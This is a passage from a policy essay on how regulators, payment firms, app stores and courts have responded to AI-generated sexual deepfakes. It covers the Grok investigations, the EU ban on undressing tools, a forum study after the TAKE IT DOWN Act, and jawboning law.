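State laws are no clearer about developers. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) identifies 11 kinds of technology that help people make, spread or profit from sexual deepfakes, from training datasets to payment processors. Several states have made it a crime to create these images but haven't clearly defined who the creator is. It could be the person who typed the prompt, the company that runs the app, or the developer of the model.

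### Investigations of X and Grok

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, 2026, about two weeks after the pictures began to spread. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the issues under investigation under the Online Safety Act, including whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content and protected children. The maximum fine is 10 percent of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

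Two days later xAI restricted image editing. Ofcom (2026) called this "a welcome development" but kept investigating. The threat of a large fine may have contributed to xAI's decision, even though Ofcom had not yet found that X had done anything wrong. Apple was also threatening to remove Grok from its store that month, so the timing can't show which threat mattered more.

Ofcom's procedure gives X several chances to defend itself. Companies must by law answer Ofcom's requests for information. If Ofcom thinks a company has broken the law, it issues a provisional decision with its evidence, and the company can respond in full before the final decision. The public can also follow the case to some extent because Ofcom, unlike Apple, must answer freedom of information requests. In its reply to one, *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, Ofcom confirmed that it had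 issued no contravention notices to X or xAI.

But Ofcom's investigation was still open nine months after it began, when Ofcom last updated its page on October 14. Ofcom also couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, because the Online Safety Act didn't cover that kind of generation, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom could therefore act on pictures people shared on X, but not on those they made privately in the Grok app, which Apple's threat did cover.

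British ministers could act faster because Parliament had already passed a law they could use. On the day Ofcom opened its case, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall announced that creating an intimate image of an adult without consent would become a crime that week, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom launches formal investigation X Grok sexualised imagery*. Kendall added that sharing such images was already a crime in Britain, even if the person shown was in underwear. British law is therefore broader than the American Act, and it applies to people who make the images as well as those who publish them.

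The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission said it will examine whether X did this when it added Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Fines under the DSA can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

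X appears to have a weak defense. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, although X had built the chatbot into its service. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Yet the Commission had not reached a decision by December 3, more than ten months after opening the case. Vergnolle notes that the US administration has pressed European regulators to scale back DSA enforcement.

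The UK Information Commissioner, who enforces privacy law, opened a separate investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) also mentions action by Malaysia and Indonesia.

### The EU's ban on undressing tools

The EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes, part of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that amends the AI Act, deals directly with what an AI system can generate. It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A related ban covers child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament approved the text on June 16 and the Council of national ministers on June 29, and the deepfake ban took effect on December 2.

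A provider can break the rule by offering either a system intended to make such material, such as an undressing app, or a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards against it. Grok in early January would have been a strong candidate for the second kind.

The regulation's preamble lists safeguards at almost every layer of a system: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, adding instructions to prompts, filtering requests and results, restricting how people use the system, and detecting abuse. A provider doesn't have to use all of them. Its measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. If users still succeed, the provider must take reasonable steps to correct the problem.

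The EU ban allows tools that make realistic nudes if they reliably collect and record the consent of the person depicted. Civitai's ban on models of real people had no such exception. The EU ban also allows cartoons and pictures that reveal no intimate parts, so many of the bikini pictures that caused the Grok scandal would still be legal under it.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Providers don't yet have final guidance on what counts as an adequate safeguard. The Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines the day the ban took effect, and people can comment until January 8, 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

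On that first afternoon, nine of the ten leading undressing sites were still online in the EU. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) attributes the count to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only one that seemed to have closed was subject to Estonian law. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the operators had known about it since July, and evidently most weren't afraid of it. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of these tools, so it may come to rely on the same chokepoints that private campaigners use.

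Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced the DSA against X. This is a fair criticism of the Grok investigation, but the DSA's duty to assess risks applies only to very large platforms. The new ban applies to small undressing sites that this duty doesn't cover.

The AI Act also gives the Commission separate powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Grok. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission can use these powers to enforce duties such as documenting a model and, for the most capable ones, managing serious risks. The powers don't come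 with a list of forbidden outputs, so the undressing ban controls deepfakes more directly.

### Did the American law reduce deepfakes?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened on three forums after the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed. The House voted on April 28, 2025, and on May 5 MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down. The site said a "critical service provider" had permanently ended service. The researchers treated the vote and the closure as a single shock.

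They counted weekly activity from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and on two pornography forums they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because a forum might have been growing anyway. So for each deepfake section they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other sections on the same site that had closely tracked it before the shock. The estimated effect in a given week is

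G = Y − (w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ)

where Y is the number of posts in the deepfake section, X₁ to Xₙ are the numbers in the other sections, and w₁ to wₙ are their weights, which can't be negative and add up to 1.

Suppose a deepfake section gets 100 posts a week before the shock, while two ordinary sections get 60 and 160. Weighting the ordinary sections by 0.6 and 0.4 matches the deepfake section, since 36 + 64 = 100. After the shock, the first ordinary section rises to 70 and the second stays at 160, so the synthetic control predicts 42 + 64 = 106 posts for the deepfake section. If it actually gets 150, the gap is 44.

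To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if it had received the shock. On Website A, the deepfake section diverged from its synthetic control more than any of the 26 other sections did, relative to how closely each had matched its control beforehand. That gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037.

| Activity | Average weekly gap | p-value |
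|---|---|---|
| 4chan: posts on the adult requests board | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Website A: deepfake posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A: newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B: posts tagged "AI-generated" | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B: newly active contributors of those posts | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B: posts tagged "Fakes" | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B: posts tagged "Celebrities" | −65 | 0.167 |

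The last two changes could easily be due to chance. Relative to average weekly posting over the whole study, the others were increases of about a third on 4chan, half on Website A and a ninth for AI-generated posts on Website B. The 4chan result is the least certain, because an outage had taken the site down for much of late April, and with only ten boards to compare, the p-value couldn't have been lower than 0.1.

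The researchers also read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and found that 86.1 percent asked for synthetic sexual images of someone. Users often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates, women without a studio or talent agency to write letters for them.

The study can't separate the effects of the law and the private cut-off, because they happened a week apart and every forum was exposed to both. The law may also have caused the cut-off. NPR suggested a connection, but nobody has confirmed it. Researchers would need a forum affected by only one of the two events to tell their effects apart.

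Posting on Website A began to diverge from its synthetic control in mid-March, around a British deadline for sites to assess their illegal content. When the researchers moved the starting date back to March 16, the average gap rose slightly, to 763 posts a week. They couldn't tell whether users were reacting to the British law or anticipating the American one. Civitai's new restrictions in April and May may also have sent some people to these forums.

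People leaving MrDeepfakes probably account for only part of the increase. That site had collected 48,734 posts in seven years, or about 134 a week, and Website A alone gained more than five times that weekly average. A simpler explanation is that AI image tools were getting better and easier to use, though MrDeepfakes may also have been much busier near the end. The synthetic control would not account for better tools, because they would increase deepfakes much more than ordinary pornography. On Website B, the "AI-generated" tag can also cover pictures of people who don't exist.

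The paper says the Act's passage "caused" some of these increases, which is a stronger claim than the design allows. The results do show that the vote and the closure together produced no visible fall in activity on these forums over the next five months. However, there was no visible enforcement of the new criminal law on these sites during the study, which ended more than seven months before platforms had to remove anything. The researchers saw no evidence of removals.

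The removal duties may not change much on these forums. Posts on 4chan usually disappear within days, so a request may arrive too late to matter. Website A appears to ignore removal requests, and its records suggest it is hosted in Belize. Website B seems to honor them and keeps a list of more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it won't host. Ofcom has fined 4chan under the British law, and 4chan is contesting Ofcom's authority.

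### Removal requests and free speech

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the FTC can penalize a platform for wrongly keeping an image, but the platform can't be held liable for removing a lawful one in good faith. Platforms will therefore tend to remove an image even when they think the request is probably bogus, much as card networks drop lawful merchants.

ModernAction's *Understanding S.146*, a guide for people who want to contact Congress about the law, warns that fraudulent removal requests could silence critics or take down legitimate material. The law's text supports that concern, because it gives the person who posted the image no way to contest its removal and sets no specific penalty for a false request. The criminal provisions don't apply to matters of public concern, but the removal duty has no such exception. A newspaper could therefore lawfully publish an intimate photo that proved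 a politician's misconduct, while a social network might still have to delete a copy posted by a reader.

The case for the rule is that intimate images spread quickly and the harm is hard to undo. A woman whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her can't wait while a platform hears both sides. Requests need a signature and a statement of good faith, which should discourage some abuse, and few intimate images have any public value.

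Congress could better protect both the person depicted and the poster by keeping the 48-hour deadline and letting the poster contest the removal afterwards. The 2026 version of the NO FAKES Act has a similar process, but it would let a platform restore disputed material unless the person depicted sues. Suing would be a heavy burden for a teenager. For intimate images, a fairer process would keep the picture down while an independent reviewer decides.

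## Legitimacy, transparency and stability compared

The main disputes differ in how quickly the target gave way, how much the public learned and what became of the change.

| Case | Who pressed | Lever | Days from demand to change | Demand public at the time? | Written rule? | Recourse | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumblr | Apple | App removal | 17, to the announcement | Partly | Yes | Appeal over a flagged post, not the rule | Eased after four years |
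| Pornhub | Visa, Mastercard | Card payments | 4 | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| OnlyFans | Banks | Payouts to creators | Unknown | No | Yes | None formal | Dropped in 6 days |
| Steam, itch.io | Campaigners, payment firms | Card payments | Within weeks | Campaigners' letter only | Yes, but vague | To the store only | Itch.io relisted free games |
| Civitai | Card processors | Card payments | About 110–140, from first ultimatum to likeness ban | No | Yes | Appeal over a removed item, not the rule | Likeness ban yes; sexual content moved to a second site |
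| Grok | Apple | Threat of app removal | About 30 at most | No | Not at the time | Developer could appeal to Apple | Mostly, with gaps |
| Character.AI | Disney | Legal letter | About 7 | A week later | No | Courts, for the company | Company says so |
| Sora 2 characters | Studios, agencies | Threat of lawsuits | No dated demand; 4 after launch | Partly | Altman's post | Courts, for the company | Until the app closed |
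| Seedance 2.0 | Studios | Legal letters | About 3 to a promise, over a month to safeguards | Yes | Partly | Courts, for the company | Yes, and expanded |
| ChatGPT adult mode | Investors, staff, advisers | No documented threat | Unknown | No | No | None | Still on hold |
| Insurers | Insurers | Exclusions, conditions of cover | No documented change to a model | Filings are public | Yes | Negotiation; state regulators | Exclusions in force |
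| Claude at the Pentagon | Defense Department | Contract, security designation | Anthropic refused | Yes | Disputed contract terms | Courts | Courts split |
| Comet | Amazon | Legal letter, lawsuit | Perplexity refused | Within weeks | Amazon's terms | Courts | No change |
| Agents using Chase cards | JPMorgan | Declined payments | No demand; the bank blocked them | Press report | None known | Other ways to pay | Block partly open |

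Both companies that refused could defend themselves in court. Civitai had no obvious legal claim against a processor that stopped serving it, and no other way to accept card payments on its main site.

### The case for private pressure

Speed matters most when a product is already hurting people. By the more cautious of two published estimates, Grok posted at least 200,000 sexualized images of women a day in early January 2026, so each week of delay could have meant another 1.4 million. The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed quickly for a federal law, but it still took 123 days from introduction to signature, and its removal requirements took effect a year later.

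Private companies may also know more than officials do. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that specialized private regulators would understand AI developers better than a government agency would, and could write and enforce rules more cheaply. The point about understanding fits Apple, whose reviewers test each app, but not Mastercard, which said it had not evaluated any of the games in the Steam dispute.

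The freedom to choose business partners protects companies' principles as well as their profits. Few people would want a law that forced a small web host to carry an undressing app. Anthropic relied on the same freedom when it refused the Pentagon's terms, so anyone who defends Anthropic and condemns Civitai's processor needs to explain how the two cases differ. The best explanation is that the Pentagon had other suppliers, while Civitai couldn't find another processor for its main site.

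### The case against it

A private demand usually replaces one company's judgment with another's. Mastercard has no public mandate to decide which pictures people may make, but OpenAI also has none, and it decides what ChatGPT refuses every day without any outside pressure. The lack of a mandate therefore can't be the whole objection to private demands.

Different decision-makers have to please different groups. Civitai loses customers when it annoys its users, as it found in 2025, but Mastercard deals mainly with banks and loses almost nothing when Civitai bans drawings of hypnosis.

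Users also have no chance to comment on the rules, which makes the rules worse. If a payment processor had asked for comments before it set its terms for Civitai, it would have learned about the artists who used models of their own faces. The argument from knowledge therefore has limits, because a company that knows a lot about fraud may know very little about the people its rule will affect.

Competition is a poor check on these demands, which have been most effective over card payments and iPhone apps, where alternatives are fewest.

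Private pressure is easiest to justify when it protects particular people who never agreed to the risk, and goes no further than that. By that standard, Civitai's likeness ban was partly justified and its hypnosis ban was not.

### Rightsholders

Disney's position is different because it claims a legal right that a court can test. Courts tested Amazon's claims against Perplexity, as they should, but Perplexity could afford to defend itself.

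Most targets settle instead. Ball notes that the vast majority of American tort cases, which are private suits over injury or lost property, end in dismissal or settlement, so very few set a precedent. Copyright disputes over AI video could easily end the same way. The studios' August agreement with ByteDance left the law as unclear as before, and the next developer to get a letter will have no ruling to rely on.

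Rightsholders therefore have a better claim to legitimacy than card companies when they ask a developer to stop near-exact copies. Their claim is weaker when the demand covers parody, or when an estate asks for a veto that its state's law doesn't give it.

### What came out, and how

In several disputes, the public learned about the demand only after the product had changed. Apple's threat to Grok stayed private for about three months and the payment processors' ultimatum to Civitai for about nine.

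A demand seems to become known when a public body asks about it or its target has a reason to complain. Apple described its threat because three senators had written to the company. Civitai and Valve had to answer angry users. The Pentagon's internal memo became public in court. OpenAI's investors faced no similar pressure, and the public still doesn't know who they are.

Outsiders don't know what OnlyFans's banks asked for, which processor gave Civitai the ultimatum, or exactly what Apple required of Grok.

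Public bodies were more open, though not completely. The GSA published each version of its AI clause, but only extracts of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon are public.

### Whether public rules lasted longer

Some private rules ended almost at once, as OnlyFans's did. Others have lasted for years, including Pornhub's requirement that uploaders verify their identity. Civitai's promise that its main site "won't change" held for six months.

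Public decisions were hardly more stable than private ones. The GSA's clause went through three versions in under seven months. Two courts issued opposite rulings about Anthropic within a month of each other. A judge released Visa from the Fleites case and brought it back ten months later.

Public bodies explained their decisions better. Each judge published reasoning that the losing side could challenge on appeal, and many of the GSA's changes matched objections in the public comments. OnlyFans said only that it had received assurances. A company can plan around a ruling that is under appeal, because it can read the text and knows what is in dispute. Steam's open-ended clause is much harder to plan around.

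Statutes are the most durable rules, so their mistakes last too. For example, the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks an appeal process, and only Congress can add one.

### How public and private power mix

A law can create private pressure by making a middleman liable for its customers' conduct, as happened when Visa pulled back from Pornhub's advertising business. Ball notes that American law has mostly avoided this for basic services. Victims of telephone fraud, for example, can't sue the phone company. When a court or legislature does make a middleman liable, the company has a reason to police everyone it serves, but it usually has to invent the rules itself.

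Officials can also pressure the middleman directly, which is a form of jawboning. Jawboning isn't always illegal, and a definition quoted in testimony from the Hoover Institution (2025) covers attempts to persuade as well as pressure. American courts have tried to separate persuasion from pressure since 1963.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of "objectionable" titles, including the bestseller *Peyton Place*. The commission couldn't ban anything, but it told distributors that if they cooperated, it wouldn't need to recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to check whether they had complied. The Supreme Court found this unconstitutional because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats", as Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026) recounts.

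In a later case, Sheriff Tom Dart of Cook County, Illinois, disliked the sex-related advertisements on the website Backpage and wrote to card companies asking them to "immediately cease and desist" from letting people use their cards to buy ads there. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Dart had violated the First Amendment, even though the letter made no explicit threat.

### The test in *NRA v. Vullo*

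The Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) is now the leading case. Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates insurers and banks. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, alleged that she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's of London that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Vullo also wrote to insurers and banks, urging them to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA, and Lloyd's cut its ties with the group.

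The justices ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. A plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action", made to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. An offer of leniency also counts, because "comply and I'll look the other way" can be just as coercive as "comply or I'll prosecute". Some of the NRA's insurance programs really were illegal, but that did not excuse Vullo.

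Courts often look at four factors, which the Congressional Research Service (2024) lists: the official's wording and tone, the official's regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. No single factor decides the matter. The factors can be applied to the two main letters about sexual deepfakes:

| Factor | Three senators to Apple and Google, January 2026 | 47 attorneys general to payment firms, August 2025 |
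|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Urged removal of X and Grok, with sharp criticism | Urged action and asked for commitments |
| Authority over the recipient | None individually; they can propose laws | Can investigate and sue under state law |
| Recipient's reaction | Apple said it acted after complaints and news coverage | No public sign of one |
| Consequences | Appealed to the stores' own rules | Presented as questions and requests |

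The senators' letter to Apple looks like persuasion. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit reached the same conclusion about a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized Amazon over a book it sold, according to MLRC's *Ninth Circuit Holds Senator Warren's Letter to Amazon Was Protected* (2023). In Midpage's summary of the case, the points in Warren's favor were that she couldn't regulate Amazon alone, had made no threat, and had apparently not frightened the company. All three seem to apply to the senators as well.

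That view is slightly generous to senators. *Congressional Jawboning of Internet Services Isn't Actionable* (2021), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that every such letter carries an implied threat of punitive legislation. Senator Ron Wyden and his colleagues also made a broad request, asking the stores to remove all of X, a social network full of lawful speech, until Musk dealt with the images. Dart made the same mistake when he tried to cut off all of Backpage's card revenue because of some of its ads.

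Eight senators took a milder approach that month, asking technology companies how they find such images, remove them and notify victims, according to *Sen. Schiff Joins Sen. Blunt Rochester, Colleagues* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office.

The attorneys general are a more borderline case, because they have much more power over the companies they wrote to. The National Association of Attorneys General (2025) lists signatories from 44 states and three territories, so a national payment firm could hardly avoid them all. *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* (2025), from the California Attorney General's office, describes the letter as an effort to open communication, learn what the companies do and urge them to act. But according to Payment Expert (2025), the attorneys general also asked for explicit commitments to find and cut off sellers without waiting for outside reports, and cited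 earlier payment cut-offs as precedents.

The letter would probably survive a challenge because it targeted nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, which many states had already outlawed and whose makers get little protection from the First Amendment. The attorneys general would be vulnerable to a challenge if they used the same authority to push processors away from lawful AI pornography. The NRA accused Vullo of much the same thing, alleging that she targeted all business with gun groups, not just the unlawful policies.

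### What a successful claim is worth

Someone harmed by jawboning may win the legal argument but get little else. After the Supreme Court's ruling, a lower court gave Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless the law was already clear. It held that no earlier case had clearly forbidden pressure over a business activity like underwriting, according to Insurance Business' *NRA loses First Amendment appeal as court shields NY regulator*. On February 23, 2026, almost eight years after Vullo's letters, the Supreme Court declined the NRA's request for another review, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

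Proving what caused a restriction can be even harder. Lower courts found that the Biden administration had coerced social networks into removing posts about Covid-19, but in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court rejected the case. The plaintiffs had not shown that officials, rather than the networks' own policies, were responsible for the restrictions they complained of. A Civitai user who blamed the attorneys general for the likeness ban would have no case, because the ban came before their letter.

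Stopping current officials is more realistic. In April 2026, a federal judge in Chicago found that Attorney General Pam Bondi and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had probably coerced Facebook and Apple into removing a group and an app that tracked immigration agents. Bondi had boasted that "we had Apple and Google take down" similar apps, and Noem had promised to prosecute people who exposed agents' identities. The judge called such statements "intimations of a threat" in the opinion published by Reason (2026).

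The U.S. District Court's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* barred any action, "formal or informal", to pressure Facebook into suppressing the group. According to Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026), the government settled in November and accepted a permanent injunction. The injunction restrains officials, so Apple can still exclude the app under its own rules.

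Officials can also press a company to keep customers. The International Center for Law and Economics' *The New Jawboning* (2026) argues that federal agencies claiming to fight private censorship often use threats to change companies' editorial and financial decisions. The FTC's March 2026 letter to the payment firms fits that description fairly well, since the FTC has authority over the firms and warned them that refusing service could be illegal. *Vullo* doesn't settle whether such pressure is unconstitutional, because the FTC was asking the firms to serve more speakers rather than to silence one.

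### Licensed private regulators

Ball proposes to make private governance deliberate, with a public body choosing the private regulators and watching over them. The system would work like this:

1. A legislature sets up a commission that licenses private regulators with technical expertise and independence from the industry.
2. An AI developer can choose to join one. The regulator publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer every year.
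3. A certified developer can't be sued in tort for harm that others cause by misusing its model, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
4. The regulator can withdraw a developer's protection for breaking the standards, and the commission can withdraw the regulator's license for negligence.

Developers might all choose the most lenient regulator. Ball answers that when a regulator loses its license, every developer it certified loses protection, so careful companies would avoid a lax one. But the penalty may be too severe to use. If one regulator had certified eight of the ten largest developers, revoking its license over a failure involving one of them would expose all eight to lawsuits, and the commission would be under great pressure to find a reason not to do it.

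Independence is another difficulty, because many people with the right skills work for AI developers or own shares in them. Ball suggests making staff sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off the regulators' boards, and capping the proportion of staff from the industry. These rules would help, but a regulator would still depend on the developers that choose it, much as AIUC's auditors do.

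The plan is clearly more legitimate than a processor's private ultimatum, because an elected legislature would have authorized it. The standards would also be public. But Ball wants few restrictions on how the private regulators work, and the proposal doesn't require them to consult the public.

The plan would also leave most of the pressure described here in place. It protects against tort claims but not statutory ones, so Disney could still send a letter alleging copyright infringement. Apple and Mastercard could still drop a developer without a lawsuit. Ball designed the plan to address the gravest harms, such as cyberattacks and physical injury, not to decide whether adults may have erotica, so this gap isn't really a flaw.

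Lawmakers could adapt the idea to payments. An image site might earn a certificate by checking that the people depicted had consented, and a card network that served a certified site would be safe from suits like Fleites's. The network would have one less reason to refuse, though it could still do so to protect its brand. But victims could no longer sue the network if the certified site failed to protect them.

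### Schemes that rely on the market

Tomei and colleagues want standard disclosures about AI systems, including a model's intended behavior, so that insurers, auditors, customers and investors can reward safer developers.

Tomei and colleagues' example from commercial property shows when private pressure works. Insurers raised premiums for buildings in places prone to natural disasters, and some owners responded by installing new roofs. Those owners paid for the roofs and also got the lower premiums. A woman in a deepfake, by contrast, isn't a customer of the company that made it, so she can't take her business elsewhere. Their formula for valuing an AI investment includes only the investor's own returns, unless someone deliberately adds the harm to others.

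Disclosure would still help outsiders judge private pressure, particularly if developers had to report who asked for a change as well as what changed.

### Published demands, notice, reasons and appeal

Some simpler remedies wouldn't need a new regulator. The most useful would be for a developer that changes its rules at another company's request to publish who asked and when, what they wanted, and which contract term or law they cited. Developers could do this today, but Civitai never named its processor, presumably because it needed the industry's goodwill. A duty to disclose would work better if it fell on the company making the demand.

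People can use a notice period before removal to copy abusive material, as some did at Civitai, so its length should depend on the content. A month would be reasonable for lawful drawings, but platforms should remove nonconsensual sexual images immediately.

Reasons are of little use if they merely repeat a vague rule. A developer who is told "This game depicts a child in a sexual scene" can fix the problem or dispute the claim, but learns nothing from "This game may damage our goodwill."

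An affected merchant should be able to appeal to the processor and then to the card network, because an appeal has to reach whoever made the decision. Hearing 500 appeals a year at $2,000 each would cost a network $1 million, which Visa could easily afford but a small processor might not. The heaviest duties should therefore fall on the companies that are hardest to replace.

A law would probably be necessary, because a company with no close competitor has little incentive to disclose its reasons voluntarily. The Fair Access to Banking Act would require written reasons for refusals. But a law that let officials decide whether a reason was good enough would give them a new way to pressure payment firms, a danger that the International Center for Law and Economics describes. It would be safer to require the company to publish its reason and leave the judgment to customers, journalists and,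 where someone has a legal claim, the courts.

### Whether private rules crowd out public ones

Effective private regulation may give governments less reason to regulate and less chance to build the expertise they need. Trout calls this concern very warranted and cites Anton Leicht's article *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*.

Trout replies that private and public rules can support each other. Companies may police themselves better when they expect the government to step in if they fail. Joint programs can collect data on accidents. Private rules can also serve as trials for public ones, as when insurers backed the airbag and then lobbied the government to require it.

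The history of deepfake rules mostly supports Trout. Apple's action against Grok didn't stop the EU from banning undressing tools later that year. The private agreements that followed the Stop Online Piracy Act's failure are a better example for the other side, because Congress never had to vote on them.

Trout's critics are right to worry about the loss of expertise. Apple and the card networks hold most of the information about how their rules work, and governments often have to ask them for it, as Senator Ossoff did. Without that information, officials will struggle to write a good rule for app stores or to tell whether Apple is following its own rules.
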